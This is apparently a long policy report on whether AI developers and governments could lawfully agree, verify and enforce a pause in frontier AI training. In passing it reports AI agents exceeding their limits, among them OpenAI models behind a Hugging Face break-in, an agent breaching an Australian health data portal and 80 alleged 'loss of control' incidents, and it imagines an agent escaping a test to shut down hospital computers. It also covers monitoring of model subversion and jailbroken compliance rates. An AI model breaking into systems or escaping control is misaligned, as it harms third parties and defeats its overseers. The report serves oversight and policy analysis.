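The FRONTIER Act, which two members of the House introduced in July, would make developers publish plans for managing severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to independent review. Its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Senate negotiators have discussed involving federal courts if the government wants to block an unsafe model, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

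Anthropic's draft bill would let a federal judge suspend a model over an imminent risk of catastrophe, but it defines that risk narrowly. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the model would have to threaten to cause over $1 billion of damage, or to kill or seriously injure over 50 people, through a cyberattack, a biological weapon or an escape from its developer's control. Outside evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no other federal agency could act against the model.

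Under this bill, a judge could stop developer A's virus-designing model. But B and C could continue unless the department showed that their models posed the same imminent risk, which would be difficult if the models were still in training. If B and C agreed with A to stop anyway, they would face the same antitrust problem as today. For the government to order a coordinated pause, Congress would have to let it stop similar models before each one had failed its own test.

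### European and British law

An American exemption would not bind the European Commission or Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), and the leading American developers sell their models in both markets. European officials don't need to prove a formal agreement if they can show an unlawful exchange of information or a "concerted practice", in which companies knowingly coordinate instead of deciding independently, as Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) explains in a discussion of pricing software. If one developer privately warned two others about a failed test and all three then paused, the Commission might see a concerted practice even if none of them had promised anything.

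Sharing information through an intermediary may not remove the legal risk either. In February 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority began investigating whether large hotel chains had shared information through a common data provider. A mutual auditor would also pass information between competitors, although that information would be about dangerous capabilities. The auditor could reduce the risk by telling each developer only what it needed to know to make its models safe.

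EU law exempts agreements that promote technical or economic progress if they give consumers a fair share of the benefits, restrict competition no more than necessary and leave enough competition in place. British law has a similar exemption. A short pause to fix a specific fault might qualify, but the last condition would be hard to meet if every frontier developer took part.

The Commission has punished companies for holding back technology before. Several carmakers had legitimately worked together to reduce emissions, but then agreed not to do better than the law required. The Commission fined them about a billion dollars, Clubic reports. Developers that agreed on common safeguards would therefore need to leave each company free to adopt stronger ones. Roger Alford, a law professor at Notre Dame and former deputy head of the US antitrust division, warns that an agreement not to deploy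 safety measures could also bring charges in America, because competitors are not allowed to agree to keep their products worse.

Companies that break competition law may owe more in damages than in fines. In 2020 the European Commission fined several buyers of ethylene, a chemical used in plastics, a total of €260 million for coordinating their price negotiations. By mid-2026, sellers were reportedly claiming more than €10 billion in damages, nearly 40 times the fines. Courts may award far less, and an AI pause would be a very different case, but the claims give developers' lawyers another reason to advise against an agreement that only the American government had approved.

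## Can developers and governments check that a limit is kept?

Even if the law allowed a joint pause, a developer would not want to give up its lead without evidence that its rivals had stopped. That evidence is harder to get for some promises than for others.

### Four promises

A promise not to release a model is the easiest kind to check, because customers, journalists and rivals notice when a model goes on sale or its weights appear online. An outsider mainly has to work out which model a product contains. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, so in their case an outsider would have to test the product's safeguards as well as check its name.

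If a developer promises to restrict who uses a model, anyone can check part of the promise by opening an ordinary account and sending requests that the safeguards should block. To check the rest, an outsider would need the list of approved users and evidence of how the developer verified them.

A promise not to use a model internally is much harder to check than a promise not to release it, because the public can't see internal use. To check that Anthropic kept to its 14-day wait, for example, someone would have to read the logs of individual research jobs and judge whether each one was meant to make future models more capable.

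Training a stronger model leaves larger physical traces, since it keeps many thousands of chips busy for weeks or months. But serving customers also keeps chips busy, so an outsider would have to observe how much computing power the developer has and what it uses it for. If the limit concerns capability, the outsider would also have to test the resulting model, or at least repeat the developer's measurement of its perplexity.

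### Evaluators inside the companies

METR reviewed some of Anthropic's risk assessments before it had access close to an employee's. For its review of a pilot risk report, METR (2025) relied partly on internal documents that Anthropic shared, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. A reviewer with such limited access can find weak arguments in a report but may never learn what the company left out.

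Embedded evaluators are supposed to close that gap. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) explains that Amodei borrowed the idea from banking, where regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks to spot risks before they hurt the public. The examiners can look at a bank's records and question its staff without waiting for the bank to send a report. But they work for the state and a bank can't turn them away, whereas an AI developer chooses its evaluators and can stop inviting them unless a law forbids it.

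On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access". They would verify that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains models and how the finished models behave. The Indian Express reported that they would get desks, badges, company laptops and permissions mostly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Altman promised the same access at OpenAI that day.

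The White House Accord, signed 17 days later, extended outside review to Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. But a company can comply with it while giving its evaluator much less access than an employee has.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic argues that it can't make all its safety information public because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. It therefore wants independent evaluators to see the information and publish reasoned conclusions. METR was the first evaluator Anthropic admitted. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic staff can talk to them much as they would to a colleague working on alignment.

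METR still has no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. It could examine the safeguards on a restricted model, but without customer data it might not be able to confirm who uses the model.

METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, though Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, says Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what evaluators published because they feared leaking trade secrets. It says Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

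The first results from this arrangement are in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR reports that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know how much they have to take on trust. But they can't check the reasoning, and METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

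A pause would be easier to report on than the speed of AI research. Whether a training run has started is a fairly simple fact, and METR could publish it without revealing how Anthropic builds its models.

Anthropic's other evaluators are less independent or have less access. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and pays for the work directly, although the two companies already had a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a developer while doing other significant business with it, a standard Accenture does not meet.

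OpenAI began with short visits by outside researchers. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days on site after the Hugging Face break-in. They had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

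In a separate pilot that ended on 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring system. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* notes that the two organisations could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted. They had also not verified OpenAI's claim that it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards.

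On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a research organisation that studies AI behaviour, and Goodfire is a company that analyses what happens inside models. The table compares their terms with those of two evaluators at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | Developer | What it assesses | Main limits |
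|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, privileged material or model architecture; some redactions |
| SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers one run; a second assessment is not yet settled |
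| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert controls, over four months | OpenAI approves the staff it can speak to and can withhold information on certain grounds |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, over six weeks | Cannot publish results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some findings |

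ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering these assessors model checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, training data and discussions with researchers, depending on what each assessment needs. Apollo Research has a team of six inside OpenAI and will publish two reports. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to publicly explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement.

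But the access is well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, which reproduces an NPR report, adds that if an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

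Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can tell the public when OpenAI refuses to confirm something, but the employee may be the only person who could have explained what is missing.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the four assessments but raises the more basic objection that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That check was the first task Amodei gave embedded evaluators, and it is the one that matters for a pause, because a six-week review of alignment tests could not confirm that a developer had stopped training for six months.

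Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes much closer, though its small team is also a problem. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He is probably right about a full audit, which would cover every model, safeguard and incident. But six people with good access could find out whether one large training run had begun.

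### Counting chips and calculations

Governments also need checks that work on a developer that would rather not invite anyone in. Most proposals start with computing power, because the most advanced models need large numbers of specialised chips, which are much easier to count than ideas. The total number of calculations in a training run is

number of chips × maximum calculations per second for each chip × share of that maximum achieved × seconds of training

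A training run of 10^27 calculations, about what leading models take, would need about 320,000 chips for 90 days if each chip can do 10^15 calculations a second and achieves 40% of that during training. If each chip, with its share of the cooling and other equipment, draws 1.4 kilowatts, the run needs about 450 megawatts, roughly the output of a medium-sized gas power station. Newer chips do more calculations for the same power, so the real figures depend on the hardware.

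An inspector can also use this formula to rule out a training run. A developer with 30,000 of these chips could do slightly less than 10^26 calculations in 90 days at the same 40%, so it could not have used 10^27 to train a model in that time. The inspector wouldn't have to see any code, but would need to know that the chip count was complete.

Governments could already ask for records of training runs. In comments to a US government agency, Anthropic (2023) proposed that developers register large runs with their national government before starting, giving details of the computing infrastructure, the intended completion date and their safety plans. The EU requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold of 10^25 calculations, or of it becoming clear that the model will. In the United States, Biden's 2023 executive order on AI led to a reporting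 duty for runs above 10^26 calculations, but Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

A register makes it easier to catch a false statement, but somebody still has to compare it with what the chips actually did. Yonadav Shavit worked out how in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a language model. Shavit's proposal has three parts:

- Software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model weights in its memory, in a form that an inspector can retrieve later.
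- The developer keeps records of each training run that are detailed enough to prove how it produced the weights in those snapshots.
- Governments track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody can gather a large number of them unnoticed.

An inspector can check a random sample of chips instead of every chip. If 5% of the chips in a data centre took part in an undeclared run, a random sample of 60 would have a probability of 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%, of including at least one of them. If only 1% took part, the inspector would need to sample about 300 chips for the same probability. These sample sizes hardly change with the size of the data centre, so inspecting a very large site need not take much longer than inspecting a small one. The calculation assumes that the snapshots are reliable.

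The inspector can also check the developer's records by repeating small parts of the training. Suppose the developer saved the model at 1,000 points during a run. The inspector could choose 20 of the intervals between those points at random, rerun the training from the start of each, and check whether the result matches the model saved at the end of that interval. This would take about 2% of the original computation. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, so the results may not match exactly, and the inspector needs a rule for how much difference to accept. Shavit divided the system into narrower technical problems like this one and left several for other researchers to solve.

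*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, 2024) argues that many of the ideal technical solutions are not yet feasible, but that greater access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often take their place. If chips can't yet be monitored remotely, inspectors can visit the site, count them and question the people who run them. On this view, governments could start verifying agreements soon if they accepted intrusive inspections.

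Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, focus on how to build a verification system that rival states would trust. They describe six largely independent layers, so that if one fails, another may still detect a violation. One layer uses security features built into AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. They conclude that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI this way, but that many of the technologies still have to be built or tested against determined opponents.

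The two reports are consistent. Visits, chip counts and registers rely on methods governments already use in other industries, and could probably confirm that a data centre was idle or much too small for a forbidden run. Confirming that a busy data centre was serving customers and not training a model requires the newer methods. A total shutdown would therefore be easier to verify than a limit that let developers keep selling their existing models, but developers are far more likely to accept the limit.

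Politically, governments are closer to tracking chips than to monitoring what they compute. In his second essay on pacing, Amodei supports three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment, according to thezvi. One of them, the Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would require exported advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location. This would help governments find out where the chips are, but not what anyone uses them for.

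### When training needs less computing power

Better algorithms weaken a fixed computing limit and also make violations harder to detect. If training became three times as efficient every year, after three years the run that needed 320,000 chips and 450 megawatts would need only about 12,000 chips and 17 megawatts. Far more companies own 12,000 chips than 320,000, and a site with 12,000 chips is much harder to distinguish from ordinary data centres.

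Anthropic allows for such gains in the rules it proposed in June. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the government would review the criteria at least once a year and eventually replace the computing threshold with one based on capability. A capability threshold would stay relevant for longer, but inspectors would have to test models instead of counting chips, and they can only test models they know about.

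The draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues sets much lower computing limits. It would ban training with more than 10^24 calculations and require owners to move any cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips to a monitored site. The lower limits leave more room for algorithms to improve before a permitted run becomes dangerous. But governments would have to monitor many small clusters, most of which have nothing to do with frontier AI.

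Limits on computing power are most useful as a temporary measure, while dangerous models still need enormous data centres, and are less useful for a ban meant to last decades.

### Satellites, courts and staff

Arms control treaties use the term "national technical means" for what a state can observe without another state's permission, mainly with satellites. A data centre of several hundred megawatts needs large buildings, cooling equipment and heavy power lines, all visible in satellite images. *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) also lists energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence as methods that need little or no cooperation from the suspected country.

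These methods can reveal an undeclared data centre or give a rough idea of its capacity. They don't show whether the chips are training a model or answering customers' questions, and they reveal almost nothing about whether a developer is keeping a promise not to use a model internally. They are mainly useful for helping inspectors decide where to look.

A government can compel companies within its borders to disclose information. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", ITPro reported. A lawsuit lets the state demand internal documents and question employees under oath. But states usually sue after something has gone wrong, so lawsuits are better at punishing violations than preventing them.

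Employees may notice a violation much earlier. Suppose 500 people know that their company is secretly training a model during a pause, and each has a 1% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or over 99%. With 20 people, it is 18%. In the earlier game with two developers, cheating was no longer worthwhile once the chance of detection passed one-third. Here, about 40 people would be enough to reach that level. Real employees don't decide independently, though, because the same fear of dismissal can keep all of them quiet.

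Employees who could report a broken limit need legal protection. California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for handling critical safety risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities, and requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal channel. An engineer who keeps the chips running might know about a secret training run but lack that responsibility, and so might not be covered by this protection. Breaking a voluntary pause may not be illegal, so an employee who reported it could have less protection than one who reported a crime.

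OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. According to thezvi, the stated reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, other employees may now hesitate to talk to evaluators. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, said that in the week he left, outside auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in access that Altman had already promised.

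### Inspection and trade secrets

An inspector who can tell exactly how a company trained a model could also help a rival copy it. Developers therefore have a legitimate reason to limit access, but they can use the same reason to hide embarrassing evidence, and outsiders can't easily tell which they are doing. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it may not ask Apollo to redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable. The rule is sensible, though its value depends on who decides what is confidential.

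Anthropic postponed its next training run partly to protect its weights better against theft. Every additional person with access to its most restricted clusters, including an inspector, increases the risk of theft, and the risk would be greater if the inspectors came from a rival country.

One partial solution, used in arms control, is to inspect only what the agreement covers. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for years, and Soviet inspectors lived beside a plant in Utah. They checked what left the gate without having to see how the engineers built the missiles. For AI, the equivalent would be to measure how many chips a computing job uses and how long it runs, without copying the model or its training data.

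Shavit's proposal is designed to keep models and data confidential in a similar way. During training, a developer could give the inspector a hash of its records, a short code that is calculated from the records and changes if anyone alters them. The hash reveals nothing useful about the model. If the inspector later has reason to examine the records, they can do so at the developer's own site and use the hash to confirm that nobody has changed them since.

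Both sides would also have to trust the equipment used for such checks. The developer needs to be sure that a monitoring device won't leak its secrets, and the inspector needs to be sure that the developer hasn't tampered with the device. Two rival governments could each examine the design and take apart devices chosen at random. But they would first have to agree on a design, which Baker, Kulp and colleagues expect to require much more research and testing.

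## Can the United States, China and other governments agree?

By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI and to tell each other about serious incidents. They had not agreed to withhold any model or limit any training run, and Trump still opposed rules that would slow American developers.

### An incident channel and a dialogue

Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed AI during trade talks in New York in September. China's commerce ministry called this the two sides' first dialogue on AI under their trade mechanism, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. The Biden administration had held talks on AI with Chinese officials in Geneva in May 2024.

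Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Washington, and on 25 and 26 September their governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical. The White House used Trump's term "SI", for super intelligence, and said the two leaders had agreed to use it, but the Chinese government wrote "AI". The White House promised the next exchange "by November", and the Chinese government promised it "in November".

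Trump and Xi described their aims differently. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). At the White House, Xi spoke of a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control".

Neither announcement defines an incident. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reported that the investor Stephen Wu asked whether the term would include a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI or a market crash, and who would answer at each end. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, says the two sides have not settled who decides when a threat is serious enough to report. China wants the same rules for both countries, so that Washington can't set the definition alone.

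Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and shuts down a hospital's computers in Shanghai. Chinese officials would see an attack coming from the United States and would want to know quickly whether the American government had ordered it. ChinaTechNews' headline compares the channel to the nuclear hotline, and the comparison fits because both sides would need a fast, trusted explanation. But a government may have no idea what a private company's model has done, whereas it knows whether it has launched its own missiles. OpenAI announced that its models were responsible for the Hugging Face break-in about a week after it happened.

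Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments first need domestic rules that make big AI companies report serious incidents. He said they would then have to agree on when to notify each other and have technical staff handle the notifications. The United States has no federal reporting rule of this kind. California's SB 53 requires companies to report to the state, which could delay a warning to Beijing even if a company reported immediately.

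Huxiu traces the channel to an American mistake in the spring. Citing CNN, it says an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship, and the chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off for a boarding operation when a senior analyst noticed the report was baseless. CNN published the story on 18 September, two days before the talks in New York. Neither government has connected the two events, and the dates alone are weak evidence that one led to the other.

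### What the November meetings produced

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Nine days earlier, Bessent had said he expected the two governments to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This exchange would help with a later agreement, since governments that test models differently will disagree about which ones are dangerous.

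Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This was the main result he reported, and it appears to be broader than the November 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

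The understanding is also vague. It appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) found that neither government had explained how it would work. Using drones that choose small targets themselves might not count as "major" military action. Requiring a person's involvement may also achieve little if that person has only a few seconds to approve a machine's recommendation. In CNN's account of the cargo ship, people were involved throughout, and most of them believed the chatbot.

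Xi's reported remarks were more general. He said the two countries should communicate more to prevent AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to a Xinhua account in UDN's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識*. Trump told Fox News afterwards that both leaders wanted to regulate AI for safety and would work together on reasonable rules. This is hard to reconcile with his wish in September to leave AI exactly where it was, and might signal a change of policy, but he announced no rule.

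The next round of the official dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. It is unclear whether that round took place or what it produced. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen, so the two countries loosely kept their promise of another exchange in November. But a conversation between presidents can't replace a meeting of specialists who compare test methods and decide what to report.

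### China's case

Chinese state media have attacked the American calls for a slowdown. The *Global Times*, a nationalist newspaper owned by the Communist Party, wrote that Amodei's September proposal was meant to curb China's AI development and "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology", according to Alberto.

Amodei does want to keep the United States ahead by denying China advanced chips. The charge is less convincing against his proposals for American companies. A waiting period before each new model helps build its successor would slow Anthropic and OpenAI, and Chinese developers could use the time to catch up unless they had to wait too. From Beijing's point of view, though, the chip restrictions and the proposals for American companies belong to one plan, which doesn't offer China more chips in return for cooperation.

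China's official proposals put more weight on access to AI. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, from October 2023, opposed using technological monopolies and coercive measures to obstruct other countries' development of AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai. The action plan that China published with the proposal supported a central role for the United Nations and the sharing of open-source AI. Poorer countries have good reason to like this, since they could use capable models without depending on an American company. But sharing models freely conflicts with withholding the dangerous ones, and the plan doesn't define when a model becomes too dangerous to share.

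China also regulates its own companies. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The authorities can therefore keep a chatbot off the market. The assessment mostly covers banned political content, discrimination and personal data, and the 2023 rules don't apply to models used only inside a company.

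The AI Safety Governance Framework from a Chinese national standards committee, revised in September 2025, covers more extreme dangers, including loss of control and help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The framework is guidance, and it sets no capability threshold at which a developer must stop. Chinese officials already have the power to block a release, which US officials mostly lack, but no published rule requires them to block a model because it could help someone make a virus.

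### Chinese developers and open weights

Three Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, had still not published safety frameworks when METR made its 2025 comparison. DeepSeek and Alibaba joined separate commitments, which set no common threshold at which a company must withhold a model.

The most detailed Chinese framework of that period came from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and the consultancy Concordia AI. Published in July 2025, it set "red lines" that a model must not cross and "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings. The laboratory then tested leading Chinese and foreign models for dangers including cyberattacks, biological weapons and deception. Some models crossed yellow lines, but none crossed a red one. So Chinese researchers can write thresholds and test against them, much as Western developers do, but commercial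 developers such as DeepSeek had no obligation to use the results.

Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, which makes any safeguard easier to remove. DeepSeek acknowledged in a *Nature* article in September 2025 that people could retrain a public model in ways that weaken its safeguards. The same month, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. This result is consistent with DeepSeek's warning, although the centre belongs to a government that competes with China and all the models tested are now old.

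A later restriction can't undo the public release of a model's weights. Suppose a developer in Hangzhou publishes a model, and two months later researchers find that a retrained copy can write working attacks on hospital software. China could order the developer to delete the file, and the United States could ban American websites from hosting it, but thousands of people would already have copies. The Commerce Department's order against Fable 5 worked because Anthropic had kept the weights private.

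Chinese developers would lose customers by closing their models. Huxiu reports that on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which programmers use many companies' models, Chinese models now process about three times as much text as American ones. A year earlier, American models had 76% of the traffic. The shift suggests that much of the Chinese developers' business depends on their models being cheap and easy to obtain. It doesn't mean that Chinese models lead worldwide, because OpenRouter's figures leave out most people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly.

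Chinese companies don't always publish their models' weights. Alibaba kept the weights of Qwen4-Max private, so it could still restrict that model if it found a serious danger.

### Whether to tighten chip controls before an agreement

Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", and he welcomed the incident channel. The three bills that he and OpenAI support would require closer tracking of exported chips, limit the chipmaking equipment China can buy, and ban sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. The Business Times reported that lawmakers were negotiating in early December over whether to add them to a defence bill that Congress has to pass by the end of the year.

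The Commerce Department had already moved in this direction on 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, by further restricting China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. Bessent said afterwards that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence.

Chip controls affect what China could gain from an agreement. Suppose Chinese developers are nine months behind, the middle of Amodei's range. Three cases show the conflict:

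- If both countries halve their speed, China needs 18 months to reach today's American level, and the Americans will have moved on by then.
- If both promise not to go beyond today's American level, China reaches it in nine months and the American lead disappears.
- If the same promise comes with chip controls that halve China's speed, the lead lasts 18 months.

China therefore has more reason to accept a fixed ceiling than an equal slowdown, while the United States has more reason to accept the slowdown. Tighter chip controls let American developers keep their lead for longer under a ceiling, which makes the ceiling easier for Washington to accept but less attractive to Beijing. The main argument that controls obstruct an agreement is that a country that can't buy the best chips may see a common limit as a way to keep it behind.

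The evidence so far is mixed. Huxiu notes that the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, kept chip controls off the agenda for the September summit. Earlier that month, American agencies had accused six Chinese companies of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of someone else's model. China rejected the charge and attended the talks anyway. The November restrictions didn't stop the Shenzhen meeting either. But China gives up very little by agreeing to talk, so these cases don't show that it would accept a limit on its models while the United States tightened the controls.

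American specialists disagree about how the size of the US lead over China affects talks. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that Trump's confidence in that lead "gives him more leeway" to approve talks. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told a panel that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates cooperation. If McGuire is right, a bigger lead could help by convincing Beijing that it can't catch up. But it could also persuade Chinese leaders that they must build their own chips, no matter what it takes.

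The United States, China and other governments are already trying to agree. Bessent said China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips because it wanted to develop its own, though he thought China was probably many years behind. American tracking rules would show where exported Nvidia chips were, but inspectors would need Chinese records to count Chinese chips. Export controls might therefore slow China's training now but make a later agreement harder to check.

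Washington could offer to relax the controls in stages if China allowed inspections and kept to a limit, which would give Beijing a reason to sign. Relaxing them would also give up a lead that, in Amodei's view, American developers need in order to be careful, and Washington couldn't take back chips already sold if China later broke the agreement.

### Britain's compact and the United Nations

Other governments have started to press for their own agreement. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that nations must "draw a line in the sand" and keep people in control of AI. He relied on a letter from the UK AI Security Institute, which believed, with great uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it. The institute also had no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable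 models, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

Burnham wants the G20 to adopt a "Manchester Compact" at its summit in November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four principles. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts should check how they manage those risks. AI should also serve science and medicine and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

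Burnham spoke to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days before his speech. His office announced the conversations but did not say that either man had endorsed the compact.

Nearly any government could accept these principles, because they don't set a point at which a developer must stop. The AI Security Institute is due to publish more detail on proposed standards before the G20's December meeting in Miami. The compact's main advantage over the Paris call is that both the United States and China belong to the G20. Burnham would need both to agree, and the senior figures who spoke to Politico expected him to begin with private talks and build a coalition of willing countries, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*.

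Politico compares his plan with the G20's work on financial regulation after the 2008 crisis, when Gordon Brown was Britain's prime minister. By then, banks had already collapsed, and the main economies had regulators who could apply new rules. Few countries have equivalent regulators for AI. AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) notes that the American testing centre receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's funding.

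The timetable is also slow. If Amodei's September forecast about a swarm of AI agents were right, the danger would arrive before the Manchester summit. Burnham acknowledged that the world couldn't wait until then to act.

The United Nations is not moving any faster. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is due to meet in Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel summarises evidence without prescribing policy, and both deal only with non-military AI. They could help governments agree on the facts, but neither can order a developer to withhold a model. The institution that 20 countries proposed in September would go further by convening states over capability thresholds.

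China prefers the UN as a forum, but Trump rejects global regulation of AI. Both countries can veto binding decisions in the Security Council, so even a UN limit on frontier AI would need their agreement.

Smaller arrangements can start sooner. In November, China and Australia agreed to set up a dialogue on AI safety, governance and uses, according to UDN's *大陸澳洲共建AI對話機制 將針對安全、治理和應用交換意見*. Australia has a practical interest because an OpenAI agent had breached an Australian government health data portal.

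### Three possible agreements

The table compares three of the ways the United States and China could build on the September channel, showing what each side would give up and what the other could check.

| Agreement | What the United States gives up | What China gives up | What each side could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing incident reports | Some secrecy about its developers' failures | The same | Incidents that reach its own networks, but few that stay inside the other country |
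| A list of capabilities that developers may not release as open weights | Little, since its strongest models are mostly closed | More, since many of its leading developers publish weights | Every published model, but only after people have downloaded it |
| A common limit on training | Much of its lead, if the limit is a fixed ceiling | The chance to overtake, and some secrecy about its data centres | Large data centres, with inspectors; small or disguised training runs only with difficulty |

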